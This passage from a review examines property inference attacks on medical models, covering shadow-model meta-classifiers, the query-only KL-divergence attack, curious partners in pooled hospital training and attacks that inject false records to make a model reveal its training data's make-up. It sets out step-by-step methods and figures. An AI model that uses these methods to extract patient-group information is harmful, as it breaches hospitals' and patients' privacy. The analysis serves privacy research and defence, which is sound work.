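The result for sepsis is much weaker than the other two. If half the models in the test had the property, an accuracy of 65.4% at a 10% false-positive rate means the attack recognised only about 41% of the models without it. For diabetes the figure is about 99%. The sepsis data were slightly more skewed than the diabetes data, so the size of the skew can't explain the difference. Bukhari and colleagues do not offer a reason. Perhaps a model with only three inputs learns too little for the sex ratio to affect it much.

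The sepsis and diabetes models both took sex as an input, so the attack's success on the diabetes model shows that keeping the sex column does not reliably hide the sex ratio of the training data. A network trained on few men, for example, will have less reliable weights for men.

### How far the health results go

The sepsis network has only about 200 parameters and the heart disease network about 1,000. Their small size is a weaker objection here than it would be in other fields, because many clinical risk scores are that simple. It does mean that the attack takes little compute. Training 4,000 copies of a model that reads X-rays would take far more.

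The properties tested are a bigger problem. A hospital where 85% of the sepsis patients are women would be unusual, and an outsider could probably guess the reason from its name. The differences a hospital would want to hide are likely to be smaller. Bukhari and colleagues also report the proportion only for the models that have the property. The accuracies are hard to interpret without the proportion for the other models, because telling 80% women from 20% is much easier than telling 80% from 60%.

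One claimed advantage of the autoencoder is that it needs no labelled examples. The attacker still has to build training sets with a known share of women, but does not have to train models without the property. However, a high reconstruction error shows only that the hospital's model is unlike the shadow models, not why. In the experiments, the target and the shadow models used the same dataset, network and training settings, so the property was the main thing that could differ. A real hospital might have older patients or have trained its model for longer. The autoencoder could then reconstruct the model's weights poorly even if 80% of the hospital's patients were women, and the attacker would wrongly conclude that they were not.

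Bukhari and colleagues report that the autoencoder beat both the raw-list meta-classifier and neuron sorting, and needed fewer shadow models. They did not compare it with the set-based method, the strongest of the three approaches in Ganju and colleagues' work. They also don't describe any step for handling the order of the neurons in their own attack. The autoencoder may be detecting a property that reordering the neurons barely changes, such as the overall size of the weights in a layer, but they did not test this.

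### Choosing among several ratios

In a thesis at TU Wien, Berthold tested how well the set-based attack can estimate the share of women in the training data, rather than answer a yes-or-no question about it. The models predict from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, so the evidence is not medical. But the networks are similar in size to those of Bukhari and colleagues, and the attack targets the same property.

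Berthold divided the range from 0% to 100% women into equal bands and trained a meta-classifier to pick the correct band. Each band required 2,304 models, 256 of them as targets, so the version with 20 bands required more than 46,000 models. Berthold also compared five ways of training the meta-classifier. The best ones took the order of the bands into account, so that mistaking 10% for 90% counted as a worse error than mistaking it for 20%.

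| Number of bands | Width of each band | Best accuracy | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 points | 90% | 50% |
| 4 | 25 points | 77% | 25% |
| 5 | 20 points | 67% | 20% |
| 10 | 10 points | 47% | 10% |
| 20 | 5 points | 28% | 5% |

The attacker's estimate is about as good with 20 bands as with ten, and accuracy falls only because each band is narrower. Berthold also measured the size of the errors, and the best method's typical (root-mean-square) error was about one band with ten bands and 1.9 bands with 20, which is about 10 percentage points in both cases. Someone who ignored the model and always answered 50% would be off by about 29 points on the same measure. An estimate with a 10-point error can distinguish a women's clinic from a general hospital, but not two general hospitals with 48% and 54% women.

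Extreme ratios were the easiest to recognise. With four bands, the best method correctly classified 84% of the models in the two outer bands and about 70% of those in the two middle bands, where most hospitals would fall. Berthold also tried choosing one of four broad bands first and then one of five narrower bands inside it. This didn't improve the best method, which was 33% accurate in two steps and 35% accurate when choosing among all 20 narrow bands at once on the same test models.

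In these experiments the attacker and the owner drew their records from the same pool, so their training sets could overlap. Berthold therefore ran a second series with separate pools. When the attacker's pool was half female, the best accuracy was 87% with two bands and 64% with four, compared with 90% and 77% in the first series. When the attacker's pool was 70% female and the owner's 41%, the best accuracy was 86% with two bands and 55% with four.

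The way the attacker trained the shadow models mattered even more. With the mismatched pools, when Berthold trained them for ten passes through the data instead of one, the best accuracy dropped to 54% with two bands, close to the 50% expected by chance, and to 37% with four. Berthold attributes the drop to overfitting. In the corresponding test with a half-female pool, the meta-classifier correctly classified nearly all the shadow models it had been trained on but did much worse on the target models.

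When Berthold gave the attacker 50% more records, accuracy with four bands and one pass rose from 55% to 64% for the mismatched pools. The larger pool probably helped by making the shadow models' training data more varied. The smaller pool contained only about 18,000 men, and a shadow model trained almost entirely on men needed nearly 12,000 of them, so such models shared most of their data. An attacker with records from one small hospital would have the same difficulty.

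Even the mismatched pools came from a single survey, so the women in the attacker's data resembled those in the owner's. Patients at two hospitals would also differ in age, how ill they are and how staff record their diagnoses. An attacker could measure the effect of those differences only by testing the attack on another hospital's model whose ratio was already known.

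## Hand X-ray and hospital discharge models that can only be queried

A hospital can hide its model's weights by keeping the model on its own server and letting outsiders only send inputs and read the answers, but this gives less protection than it seems to. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (Suri, Lu and colleagues, 2022) introduced an attack that uses only a model's answers. On most of the models tested, it worked better than the best attack that reads the weights. Two of the paper's five datasets were medical: X-rays of children's hands and discharge records from Texas hospitals.

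### The two medical tests

Doctors X-ray a child's hand to estimate bone age, which is how far the skeleton has matured. The X-rays in the test come from a competition that the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) held in 2017. *BAE-ViT*, a paper on estimating bone age, reports that the training set contains 12,611 images from two American children's hospitals, and that 5,778 of them (46%) show girls' hands.

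Suri and colleagues reduced the task to predicting whether a child is older than 132 months (11 years). They put each image through a *feature extractor*, a large network already trained on other images that turns a picture into a list of numbers. A small two-layer network then made the prediction from that list. The model never received the child's sex, and the attacker tried to infer the share of girls in the training data. In another version, the model predicted the child's sex and the attacker tried to infer the share of younger children.

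The discharge records come from Texas-100X, a dataset that *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) introduced. It has 925,128 patient records from 441 hospitals. Each record gives the patient's age, sex, race and ethnicity, and details of the stay such as its length, the admission diagnosis and the charges. The model predicts which surgical procedure the patient had. Suri and colleagues kept the 20 most common of the 100 procedures and attacked three properties: the shares of women, white patients and Hispanic patients. Unlike the X-ray model, this model takes the targeted attributes as inputs.

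In both tests, the attacker and the owner held separate records, and the owner had at least twice as many. Each re-sampled their own records to reach a chosen ratio before training. For each ratio, Suri and colleagues trained 250 target models and gave the attacker 50 shadow models.

### Judging a model by its accuracy

Suri and Evans had already proposed two simple attacks that use only a model's accuracy. In the *loss test*, the attacker prepares two sets of labelled X-rays, one with 50% girls and one with 20%, and runs both through the hospital's model. If the model is more accurate on the set with 20% girls, the attacker concludes that the model's training data had 20% girls. The idea is that a model is most accurate on data like its training data.

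The loss test needs no shadow models, but it fails when one of the two sets is easier than the other. If boys' X-rays are easier to classify, every model will score higher on the set with fewer girls, whatever data it was trained on.

The *threshold test* avoids this problem by comparing the hospital's model with shadow models. The attacker measures each shadow model's accuracy on both sets and keeps the set on which the two groups of shadow models differ most in accuracy. Suppose that on this set, models trained on data with 50% girls are typically right 74% of the time, and those trained on data with 20% girls are typically right 78% of the time. The attacker then picks the cut-off that best separates the two groups, say 76%. If the hospital's model is right 79% of the time, the attacker guesses that its training data had 20% girls.

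Both tests reduce a model to one or two scores, which discards a lot of information. Two models can have the same accuracy and still make confident predictions for quite different patients.

### The KL-divergence attack

The newer attack compares models patient by patient, using the probabilities they give. It relies on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For two models *N* and *M* and an input *x*, it is

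*D*(*N*‖*M*) = Σ *N*(*x*)ᴄ · ln( *N*(*x*)ᴄ / *M*(*x*)ᴄ ),

where *N*(*x*)ᴄ is the probability that model *N* gives to answer *c*, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The divergence is zero if the two models give identical probabilities, and it grows as they move apart. The attack has five steps.

1. **Train shadow models.** The attacker trains 50 models on data with 50% girls and 50 on data with 20%.
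2. **Choose the queries.** The attacker takes X-rays from both kinds of data, half from each. The attacker does not need to know the right answers for them.
3. **Collect the probabilities.** The attacker runs the same X-rays through the hospital's model *M* and through every shadow model.
4. **Compare in pairs.** For a shadow model *N* trained on 50% girls and a shadow model *P* trained on 20%, the attacker averages the divergences over all the X-rays and computes λ = *D*(*N*‖*M*) − *D*(*P*‖*M*). If λ is positive, the hospital's model behaves more like *P*. If it is negative, the hospital's model behaves more like *N*.
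5. **Take a vote.** The attacker repeats step 4 for many pairs and goes with the overall result.

A single X-ray shows how the comparison works. Suppose the hospital's model gives a 70% probability that the child is over 11, *N* gives 68% and *P* gives 55%. Then

*D*(*N*‖*M*) = 0.68 × ln(0.68/0.70) + 0.32 × ln(0.32/0.30) ≈ 0.001

*D*(*P*‖*M*) = 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.70) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.30) ≈ 0.050

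and λ ≈ −0.049. On this X-ray, the pair favours 50% girls.

With 50 shadow models in each group, there are 2,500 possible pairs, and Suri and colleagues used a random 80% of them. They attribute the attack's success to the number of pairs, which grows much faster than the number of shadow models, but this is probably not the main reason. Their published formula adds up λ over all pairs, and this sum always has the same sign as the difference between the two groups' average divergences, so pairing doesn't change the answer. Pairing matters only in the version they ran, which takes a vote across the pairs, and its main effect there is probably to stop one unusual shadow model from swaying the result.

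A better explanation may be that the KL attack has so little to learn, since it only measures which group of shadow models is closer to the target model. An earlier query-based attack by Zhang and colleagues also uses the probabilities for a fixed set of inputs, but feeds them to a meta-classifier. With 50 shadow models for each of the two ratios, the meta-classifier has only 100 examples to learn which of many probabilities matter.

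### What the attacks achieved

The table shows how accurately four attacks tell a 50% share from a 20% share. The figure in brackets is the average accuracy at telling 50% from each of the ten other shares between 0% and 100%, in steps of ten points. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model and targeted share | Threshold test | Zhang and colleagues' meta-classifier | KL attack | White-box meta-classifier |
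|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge records, women | 50.0% (51.2%) | 50.0% (51.6%) | 89.3% (82.5%) | 50.0% (51.3%) |
| Discharge records, white patients | 50.9% (52.4%) | 50.0% (50.1%) | 86.8% (81.6%) | 50.0% (50.5%) |
| Discharge records, Hispanic patients | 50.0% (50.0%) | 50.0% (50.0%) | 78.4% (82.4%) | 50.0% (50.1%) |
| X-rays, girls | 90.0% (64.0%) | 95.4% (77.9%) | 99.9% (94.5%) | 99.4% (95.2%) |
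| X-rays, younger children (flipped test) | 95.7% (68.5%) | 99.4% (78.5%) | 99.9% (99.8%) | 66.0% (75.2%) |

On the discharge records, the three older attacks did no better than guessing, but the KL attack identified the share of women 89.3% of the time. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a model does not leak. The white-box meta-classifier, the set-based method of Ganju and colleagues, failed on these records even though it had 800 models per ratio to learn from. Suri and colleagues suggest that this is because a model's weights are much larger and more complicated to learn from than its answers. Publishing the weights would still be no safer, because anyone who has them can run the model and use the KL attack.

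The discharge results are less firm than the X-ray results, at least until someone repeats the experiment. In their discussion, Suri and colleagues describe the leakage from Texas-100X as very small and call its absence surprising. That is true of the older attacks but contradicts their own figures for the KL attack. They also left these records out of all their tests with weaker attackers.

The attack also becomes much harder when the two shares are close, which the averages don't show. Six of the ten shares are at least 30 points away from 50%. If the KL attack was at least as accurate on all six as it was on the 20% share, its accuracy on the four nearer shares of women (30%, 40%, 60% and 70%) averaged at most 72%. The same reasoning gives a maximum average accuracy of 86% on the four nearer shares of girls in the X-rays.

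The attack has since become a common benchmark. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025), a software library for testing how attacks and defences affect each other, includes an attack by Suri and colleagues as its only test of property inference.

### How many records the attack is worth

An accuracy of 89.3% means little without the two ratios, so Suri and Evans convert accuracy into a number of records. Imagine that the attacker has no model at all, but receives a few records drawn at random from the training distribution and guesses the ratio from how many of them belong to women. The *leaked-sample equivalent*, which the papers write as *n*_leaked, is the number of records that would tell the attacker as much as the attack did. For an attack with accuracy *a* and two candidate ratios *p* and *q*, with *p* below *q*, the formula is

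*n* = ln(4*a*(1 − *a*)) / ln(max(*p*/*q*, (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))).

It comes from a limit on what anyone can achieve with *n* records. Call the larger of the two fractions *r*. Suri and Evans show that the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most ln(1/*r*) for one record, and therefore at most *n* times that for *n* records. It follows that no test on *n* records can have an accuracy above

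½ + ½√(1 − *r*ⁿ).

If this limit equals *a*, then *r*ⁿ = 4*a*(1 − *a*), and taking logarithms gives the formula.

For the share of women in the discharge records, *a* = 0.893, *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.5. The two fractions are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so *r* = 0.625. The numerator is ln(4 × 0.893 × 0.107) = ln(0.382) ≈ −0.962, the denominator is ln(0.625) ≈ −0.470, and *n* is about 2.05. By this measure, the attack revealed about as much as two patient records would.

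With two real records, though, an attacker could be right at most 69.5% of the time, by guessing 50% if at least one belongs to a woman and 20% if neither does. Reaching 89.3% takes about 15 records. The formula gives a much lower number because it assumes that the attacker gets as much out of each record as the limit allows, which no real test does, so the leaked-sample equivalent is a minimum.

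The gap is far larger when the ratios are close. Suri and colleagues give the example of an attack that tells 50% from 51% with 95% accuracy. The formula gives 84 records for this attack, but someone with a real random sample would need about 27,000 to match that accuracy. This weakens the main argument for the measure, that it makes attacks on different pairs of ratios comparable.

The leaked-record count is also unreliable when an attack almost always succeeds. For the attack on the X-ray model that infers the share of girls, the paper reports 20.1 leaked records, but the rounded accuracy of 99.9% gives only about 12. When accuracy is near 100%, the count depends on digits that rounding has removed, so 20.1 means little more than "at least a dozen".

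Two records' worth of information is enough for an outsider to make a good guess at whether half or a fifth of a hospital's surgical patients are women, if the outsider already knows that one of the two is true. But it is far too little to estimate the share from scratch. With two records, the only possible estimates are 0%, 50% and 100%, and even 15 records would typically give an estimate that is 10 to 13 percentage points off.

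Suri and Evans used a white-box meta-classifier to directly estimate the share of girls in the training data of X-ray models. For shares between 20% and 80%, its mean squared error was 0.001, a typical error of about three percentage points. For such estimates, they calculate the leaked-sample equivalent as *w*(1 − *w*) divided by the squared error, where *w* is the true share, and here it averaged 269 records. A hospital that publishes the weights of such a model could therefore reveal its share of girls quite precisely. Suri and colleagues did not use the KL attack to estimate a share directly, and whether queries alone would be enough remains untested.

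### Why some shares leak more than others

One might expect a model to leak a property more readily the more closely the property is related to the model's task. Suri and colleagues tested this on models that classify photographs of celebrities:

| What the model predicts | Targeted share | Correlation | Average accuracy of the KL attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth | Wavy hair | about 0 | 62.1% |
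| Smile | Women | about 0.14 | 85.3% |
| Sex | Young people | about 0.28 | 86.3% |
| Open mouth | High cheekbones | about 0.42 | 76.7% |

Accuracy was lowest where there was no correlation but otherwise showed no clear trend. Correlation was also a poor predictor of accuracy for the X-rays. Swapping the task and the property raised the KL attack's average accuracy from 94.5% to 99.8%, even though the correlation between the two stayed the same.

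An uncorrelated property can still leak. The white-box meta-classifier was 92.0% accurate at distinguishing training sets with 50% wavy hair from those with 20%, while the KL attack was only 56.8% accurate. The proportion of wavy hair affected the model's weights but barely changed its outputs, so keeping the model on a server does help protect a property like this.

The analysis by Hartmann and colleagues suggests why correlation predicts so little. Leakage through what the model has correctly learned depends on whether changing the ratio changes the expected answer for a particular input, which a correlation across the whole dataset does not show. The discharge model receives sex, race and ethnicity as inputs, so an ideal version of it would give nearly the same answers at either ratio. Its leakage probably comes mostly from its errors, and it could make many. In *Are Attribute Inference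 Attacks Just Imputation?*, a similar network that chose among all 100 procedures was right for 61% of the patients in its training data but only 46% of new patients.

The X-ray model does not take sex as a separate input, but sex can be inferred from the images. *Beyond Human Perception* (Yune, Lee et al., 2018) reports a network that identified sex correctly from 95.9% of 1,531 hand X-rays. Two radiologists who tried 50 of the same X-rays were right 58% and 46% of the time, and did no better after studying which parts of the images the network relied on. *A two-stage deep learning approach for forensic age and sex determination* (Çatak, Ocak and Çolak, 2026) reports 94% accuracy with a network trained mostly on the RSNA images. A hospital therefore can't rely on its radiologists to judge whether its X-rays reveal sex.

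This matters for bone age because girls' skeletons mature earlier, so the same X-ray might show a ten-year-old girl or a twelve-year-old boy. A network that could not tell the sexes apart would therefore leak the share of girls, like the toy model without a sex column, while one that recognised sex perfectly would leak less in this way. The attacked models were probably somewhere in between.

That still does not explain the flipped test. The model in that test predicted sex correctly only 66% of the time, even before Suri and colleagues tried adding noise or re-sampling the data as defences, yet the attacker identified the share of younger children almost without error. A model can evidently be poor at its task and still reveal a lot about its training data. Suri and Evans had already noticed how much the X-ray models leak, but wrote that they did not understand the reason well.

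Naidu's more recent theory links leakage to fairness. Let Δ be the largest gap between two groups in how often the model answers "yes" to people with the same true label. Let *W* be the difference in the groups' shares between the two candidate datasets, averaged over the labels. Under Naidu's theorem, the attacker's advantage is at most Δ × *W*, so a model that treats both groups alike (Δ = 0) would leak nothing.

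The X-ray results show that this cannot hold for every attacker. If the candidate datasets differ only in having 50% or 20% girls, *W* is at most one third. Even at the largest possible Δ, 1, no attacker should be right more than 67% of the time, but the KL attack was right 99.9% of the time. The proof measures the attacker's advantage by how much the model's overall rate of "yes" answers changes between the datasets. That covers an attacker who looks only at this rate, but the KL attack compares the probabilities for each X-ray.

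### Attackers who know less

In the results so far, the attacker can only query the model but knows how the owner built it, receives exact probabilities and can train 100 shadow models. Suri and colleagues also tested the attack without these advantages, mostly removing one at a time.

A hospital could keep the type of model secret. On census records, where the target was a two-layer network that predicts income, an attacker inferring the share of women was right about 83% of the time on average with shadow models that were two- or three-layer networks. Accuracy fell to 70% with random forests, which combine many decision trees, and to 57% with linear regression, so the attacker needs a model of similar complexity but not the exact design. Simple targets were easier to attack. Average accuracy was 87% against linear regression and random forests, compared with 73% against neural networks,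 and the attacker was never wrong when both sides used linear regression. This is a problem for hospitals that use simple risk scores, because the type of model is easy to guess.

For images, the attacker may not know which feature extractor the owner used, or whether the owner used one. When the owner and attacker used the same extractor on the X-rays, the attacker identified the share of girls with an average accuracy of 96.7%. Accuracy fell to 91.2% when the owner trained an image network from scratch and the attacker kept the ready-made extractor. On the celebrity photographs, a similar mismatch reduced accuracy from 85.3% to 71.0%.

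The owner can also withhold the probabilities and return only the top answer. The KL formula then fails because it would require dividing by zero or taking the logarithm of zero. Suri and colleagues avoided this by assigning each answer a probability of 99%. They recovered a little more information by sending ten slightly altered copies of each input and averaging the answers. Copies of an input near the model's dividing line will get different answers, which gives a rough indication of the withheld probabilities.

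The table shows the average accuracy for these restricted attackers and for attackers with different numbers of shadow models. The X-ray column gives results for the flipped test.

| Attacker | X-rays, younger children | Census, women | Celebrity photographs, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees probabilities, 50 shadow models per ratio | 99.8% | 82.5% | 85.3% |
| 5 shadow models per ratio | 97.3% | 73.0% | 73.9% |
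| 400 shadow models per ratio | 99.8% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Sees only the top answer | 96.3% | 77.3% | 77.8% |
| Sees only the top answer, ten altered copies | 97.1% | 80.5% | 79.3% |

Hiding the probabilities lowered the attacker's accuracy by three to eight points, so a hospital gains little from it. Having to train shadow models is not much of an obstacle either. With five per ratio, ten small models in total, the attacker was still right 97.3% of the time on the X-rays, though accuracy on the other two datasets fell by about ten points.

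All these attackers had a large advantage because their records came from the same source as the owner's. Suri and colleagues concede that this assumption is strong and often unlikely to hold. They divided a single collection of X-rays between attacker and owner and split the Texas records hospital by hospital, which made the two sides' patients very similar. Berthold found with census models that accuracy can drop when the two sides' records differ more. A neighbouring hospital already treats similar patients, but an insurer would have to obtain suitable records.

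## Hospitals that pool their data when one partner is curious or adds false records

Several hospitals can pool their records to train one model on more patients than any of them has alone. Each partner is then well placed to attack the others, because it has patient records of its own, knows the training method and can query the finished model.

Partners who are not allowed to show each other patient records can use *secure multi-party computation*, a family of methods that use cryptography or protected hardware to compute a result from several parties' data without any party seeing the others' data. The computation reveals only its result, but in this case the result is a trained model, and the methods do not limit what a partner can learn from the model.

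### What a curious partner can learn

Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko (2020), in *Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning*, studied a partner who contributes genuine records and does not alter the training code, but uses the model's outputs to learn about the other partner's data. Cryptographers call such a partner "honest but curious".

Suppose hospital A wants to know whether most of hospital B's patients are women. It trains shadow models in the usual way, except that it adds its own records to every shadow training set, because the real model was trained on them too. Among the records that stand in for hospital B's patients, women are the majority in half of the sets and the minority in the other half. A meta-classifier then infers from the models' probabilities whether women are the majority. The attack needed only 100 shadow models and at most 1,000 queries.

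Two of the five datasets concerned health. One came from the Heritage Health Prize, a data-science competition, and covered more than 55,000 patients. Each partner contributed 2,000 records, and the model predicted whether a patient would spend any days in hospital. The other dataset contained 4,115 online reviews of paediatricians and ophthalmologists. The model predicted whether a review was favourable, and the attacker tried to infer which specialty most of the other partner's reviews were about.

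In each test, the attacker's own data had a 33:67 split, and the attacker had to decide whether the other partner's data had the same split or the reverse. The table shows the attack's accuracy when the partners kept the sensitive column and when they deleted it before training.

| Data | Targeted property | Column kept | Column deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | Sex | 61% | 59% |
| Health records | Number of medical claims | 75% | 71% |
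| Reviews of doctors | Specialty | (no such column) | 74% |
| Census | Sex | 83% | 81% |
| Census | Income | 98% | 96% |
| Crime rates of communities | Income | 78% | 60% |

The result for sex in the health records is weak, because Zhang and colleagues tested each attack on 100 datasets, and guessing would get at least 59 of them right about 4% of the time. When the attacker had 4,000 auxiliary records instead of 10,000, accuracy on the health records with the column deleted fell to 55% for sex and 56% for the number of claims.

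Pooling makes the attack harder, because hospital A's own patients dilute the signal. If both hospitals contribute equally, changing hospital B's share from 33% to 67% moves the pooled share only from 33% to 50%. In a consortium of ten equal hospitals, the same change at one of them would move the pooled share by 3.4 percentage points, and hospital A could not tell which partner was responsible. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the signal weakens with more partners but did not measure by how much.

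A hospital that joins late has less protection. If another partner queries the model before and after the newcomer's data are added, the changes in its output can give clues about the newcomer's patients. In tests on census data without the sex column, an attacker using this method could correctly tell whether the newcomer's records were mostly men's or mostly women's 63% to 87% of the time. A consortium could make this attack harder by admitting several hospitals at once.

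The benefit of pooling also varied. In the tests on the health records, the joint model was more accurate than the honest partner's own model by 0.6 percentage points when the target was sex and by 3.1 points when it was the number of claims. A hospital that expects to gain half a point has less reason to accept the risk.

### Why deleting the column does not stop the leak

Deleting the sensitive column lowered the attack's accuracy by 18 points on the crime data but by only two to four points on the health and census records. Other columns contain much of the same information. In the health records, 24 of the other 139 columns were noticeably correlated with sex, including the number of providers a patient had seen, and 54 were correlated with the number of claims. Within each dataset, the attack was more accurate for the property with more correlated columns.

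Zhang and colleagues also added an invented property to the census and health records to control what it was related to. When it was related to the outcome, the attack was right 74% to 100% of the time. When it was related only to some of the other columns, the attack mostly did little better than guessing. It reached 72% to 79% only against logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs, when the model used three columns.

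Deleting the column raised the attacker's accuracy from 74% to 98% in one case, where neural networks were trained on the health records and the invented property was related to the outcome but not to the other columns. The toy example with one symptom leaks for the same reason.

### Partners who add false records

A partner who learns too little by collaborating honestly might add false records to the pooled data. Adding or altering training records to change what a model learns or reveals is called *poisoning*. Earlier attackers mostly used it to make a model less accurate. *Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021) showed that it can also make a model reveal more about the other partners' data.

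The false records all have the targeted property and the same outcome, so the model learns a false association between the two. It learns the true association from genuine records with the property. The more of these there are, the weaker the false association in the finished model, so the attacker can infer from its strength how common the property is.

Let *p* be the share of false records in the training data, *t* the share of genuine records with the property, and *r* the true risk for a certain kind of patient with the property. For such a patient, an ideal model trained on the mixture predicts

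*r*′ = ( *p* + *t*(1 − *p*)*r* ) / ( *p* + *t*(1 − *p*) ).

Suppose the property is being a woman, 10% of the records are false, and the true risk is 40%. If 30% of the genuine patients are women, the model predicts a risk for women of (0.10 + 0.27 × 0.4) / 0.37 ≈ 56%. If 70% are women, it predicts (0.10 + 0.63 × 0.4) / 0.73 ≈ 48%. The model's top answer is "yes" in the first case and "no" in the second, so a partner who sees only the top answer can tell which case is true.

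Chase and colleagues proved that such an attack succeeds with high probability under two conditions. The training method must produce a nearly ideal model even from the mixed data, and enough patients with the property must have outcomes that are hard to predict. The first condition implies that a better model is easier to attack, and the experiments support this. With 1,000 training records, the attack was 100% accurate against the smallest neural network but 81% accurate against one with five hidden layers, which needs more data to learn well. Accuracy against the larger network rose to 92% when it was trained on 10,000 records and the attacker had more shadow models.

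The proof also shows that poisoning lets an attacker learn about more properties. Without it, a model leaks most about properties relevant to its task. A partner who adds false records makes the chosen property relevant, even if it is unrelated to the outcome. Chase and colleagues tested this by adding a column of random values to census records. The table gives the attack's accuracy with and without false records, for training sets of 1,000 records.

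| Targeted share | No false records | With false records | Share of records that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, 40% or 60% | 61% | 99% | 3% |
| Black people, 10% or 25% | 55% | 97% | 5% |
| Random column, 5% or 15% | 50% | 100% | 5% |

In the first row, adding 30 false records raised the attacker's accuracy from slightly better than guessing to nearly perfect. The attack also worked on a spam filter trained on company emails. With about 10% false records, the attacker could tell more than 90% of the time whether 5% or 10% of the emails were negative in tone, even though the data had no column for tone.

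### Getting by with fewer false records

*SNAP* (Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues, 2022) reduced both the number of false records and the computing the attack requires. The attack uses the model's probabilities, which shift even when the false records are too few to change the top answer. The attacker can measure this shift for hundreds of patients using one model. The shifts cluster around a different average for each candidate ratio, so instead of training a meta-classifier, the attacker uses at most four shadow models per ratio to find the averages and place a cut-off between them.

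The attack needed the smallest share of false records when the group was small. On census data, with 0.4% of the records false, it was 96% accurate at telling whether women in sales jobs made up 1% or 3.5% of the records. For large groups, accuracy exceeded 90% with 5% false records, and a refined version of the attack came close to 90% with 1.5%. Without false records, the attack's accuracy was close to that of guessing.

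Chaudhari and colleagues also report that their attack, SNAP, greatly improves on the one by Chase and colleagues. With 3% false records, SNAP could tell whether the training data was 30% or 50% women with 91% accuracy in 13.6 seconds, compared with 57% accuracy in 768 seconds for the older attack. The 57% is hard to reconcile with the 99% in the original paper, which also used 3% false records and a gap of 20 percentage points, though with different data sizes. Chaudhari and colleagues had to rebuild the older attack because its code was not public, although one of its inventors helped them. The gain in accuracy is therefore uncertain. The reduction in computing is easier to believe, because SNAP trains a few shadow models instead of hundreds.

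SNAP can also estimate a share without being given two candidates. It starts from a guess of 50% and repeatedly halves the range in which the true share could lie. This worked well for small groups. The true share of construction workers was 3.0%, and the average estimate was 3.1% with 1% false records, compared with 32.6% without any. The results for large groups are less convincing. With 5% false records, the estimate for women was 50.0%, close to the true 52.1%, but the search starts at 50%, so it may have stopped there.

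### Testing whether a group occurs at all

An attacker needs very few false records to find out whether the data contain anyone with the property. Suppose the other hospitals have ten patients from a small group, one of whom has the outcome, and the attacker adds eight false patients from that group who all have it. The rate in the group is then 9 out of 18, or 50%. If the other hospitals have no patients from the group, the rate is 8 out of 8, or 100%. If the model learned the group's rate exactly, the difference would be obvious, however many other patients were in the data.

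Chaudhari and colleagues tested this on three groups in census data, such as people born in Germany. Each group was either absent or made up between 0.05% and 0.2% of the records. In a dataset of 20,000 patients, 0.05% would be ten people. Adding eight false records raised the attack's accuracy from between 29% and 62% to at least 95% for each group.

An answer about so few people is nearly a fact about individuals. If a small town has one family with a certain inherited disease, learning that the local hospital's data include someone with that disease probably reveals who the patient is. Unlike in membership inference, the attacker does not need anyone's full record. Domingo-Ferrer's argument fits this case least well. A large consortium offers some protection, since the attacker learns only that one of the other hospitals has such a patient.

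### Combining attacks

A curious partner can also improve the attack without changing the training data. Liu and colleagues combined property inference with *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model changes its answer. How much alteration an image needs depends partly on the make-up of the training data, so they gave the meta-classifier these amounts as well as the model's probabilities. Accuracy at distinguishing a 20:80 split from an even one rose by 2 to 13 percentage points across all nine combinations of image dataset and network. The best result was 96%, up from 89%, a gain they consider equivalent to adding at least 300 shadow models. They measured each accuracy on only 100 models, so the individual gains are imprecise, but an improvement in all nine combinations is unlikely to be luck.

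Another recent attack requires neither shadow models nor false records. In *multitask learning*, participants jointly train a model, sharing most of it and each adding a final part for their own task. The shared part turns every input into a list of numbers. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* shows that the lists for a task's data depend on one another more strongly if that task was part of the training. An attacker can therefore infer whether a whole task, or a whole person's data, was included. The attack worked on photographs and on text from a programming forum even when the attacker had only examples that were not used in training, though it was stronger with the original training examples. If each hospital's patients formed a task, an outsider with similar patients might be able to tell whether a particular hospital took part, but nobody has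 tested this on medical data.

A partner could tamper with the starting model instead of the records, and checking the partners' records would not detect this. Hospitals often adapt a model that someone else has trained on other images to their own. *Manipulating Transfer Learning for Property Inference* (2023) studies a supplier who prepares the starting model so that the adapted version reveals whether a certain group, such as older people, was in the hospitals' training data.

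### How well the assumptions fit a hospital consortium

Researchers disagree about whether poisoning is a realistic threat. Liu and colleagues left it out of their study because it requires an attacker who can interfere both during training and afterwards, an assumption they consider "overly strong". Zhang and colleagues assumed an honest partner, partly because false data could spoil the model and, if discovered, destroy the other side's trust. Chase and colleagues think it is not unusual for partners in joint training to control some of the data.

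In a consortium, some of the attacks' assumptions hold almost by definition, because every partner supplies part of the data, knows the training method and the columns, and has patient records for training shadow models. If 20 hospitals contribute equally, each controls 5% of the records. One hospital would have to falsify 8% of its contribution to poison 0.4% of the pooled data, and 30% to poison 1.5%. The eight poisoned records used in the existence test would be a tiny part of any hospital's contribution.

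Access to the finished model is equally hard to avoid, because the hospitals collaborate in order to use it. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries but did not test this defence. It looks unpromising, because in one of their tests with 5% false records, 100 queries were enough for 92% accuracy. A hospital using the model in its clinics could easily send that many in routine use.

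The weakest assumption may be that a hospital would want to poison the shared model. Its own doctors would use that model, and the errors would mostly affect patients with the targeted property. In the worked example, women whose true risk is 40% receive a prediction of 48% or 56%, which might lead to unnecessary treatment. The hospital would also have to choose the property before training. A dishonest employee, or an intruder who can alter the data a hospital sends, might care less about these drawbacks. Chase and colleagues mention malicious software on data-collection devices as one way to tamper with the data.

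### Checks on contributed data

Testing the finished model's overall accuracy would probably not expose the false records. Chase and colleagues found that as the share of false records grew, the model's positive predictions became slightly less reliable, but it identified more of the actual positive cases. In tests of SNAP, a score that combines these two measures fell by at most 8% for large groups and barely changed when there were few false records.

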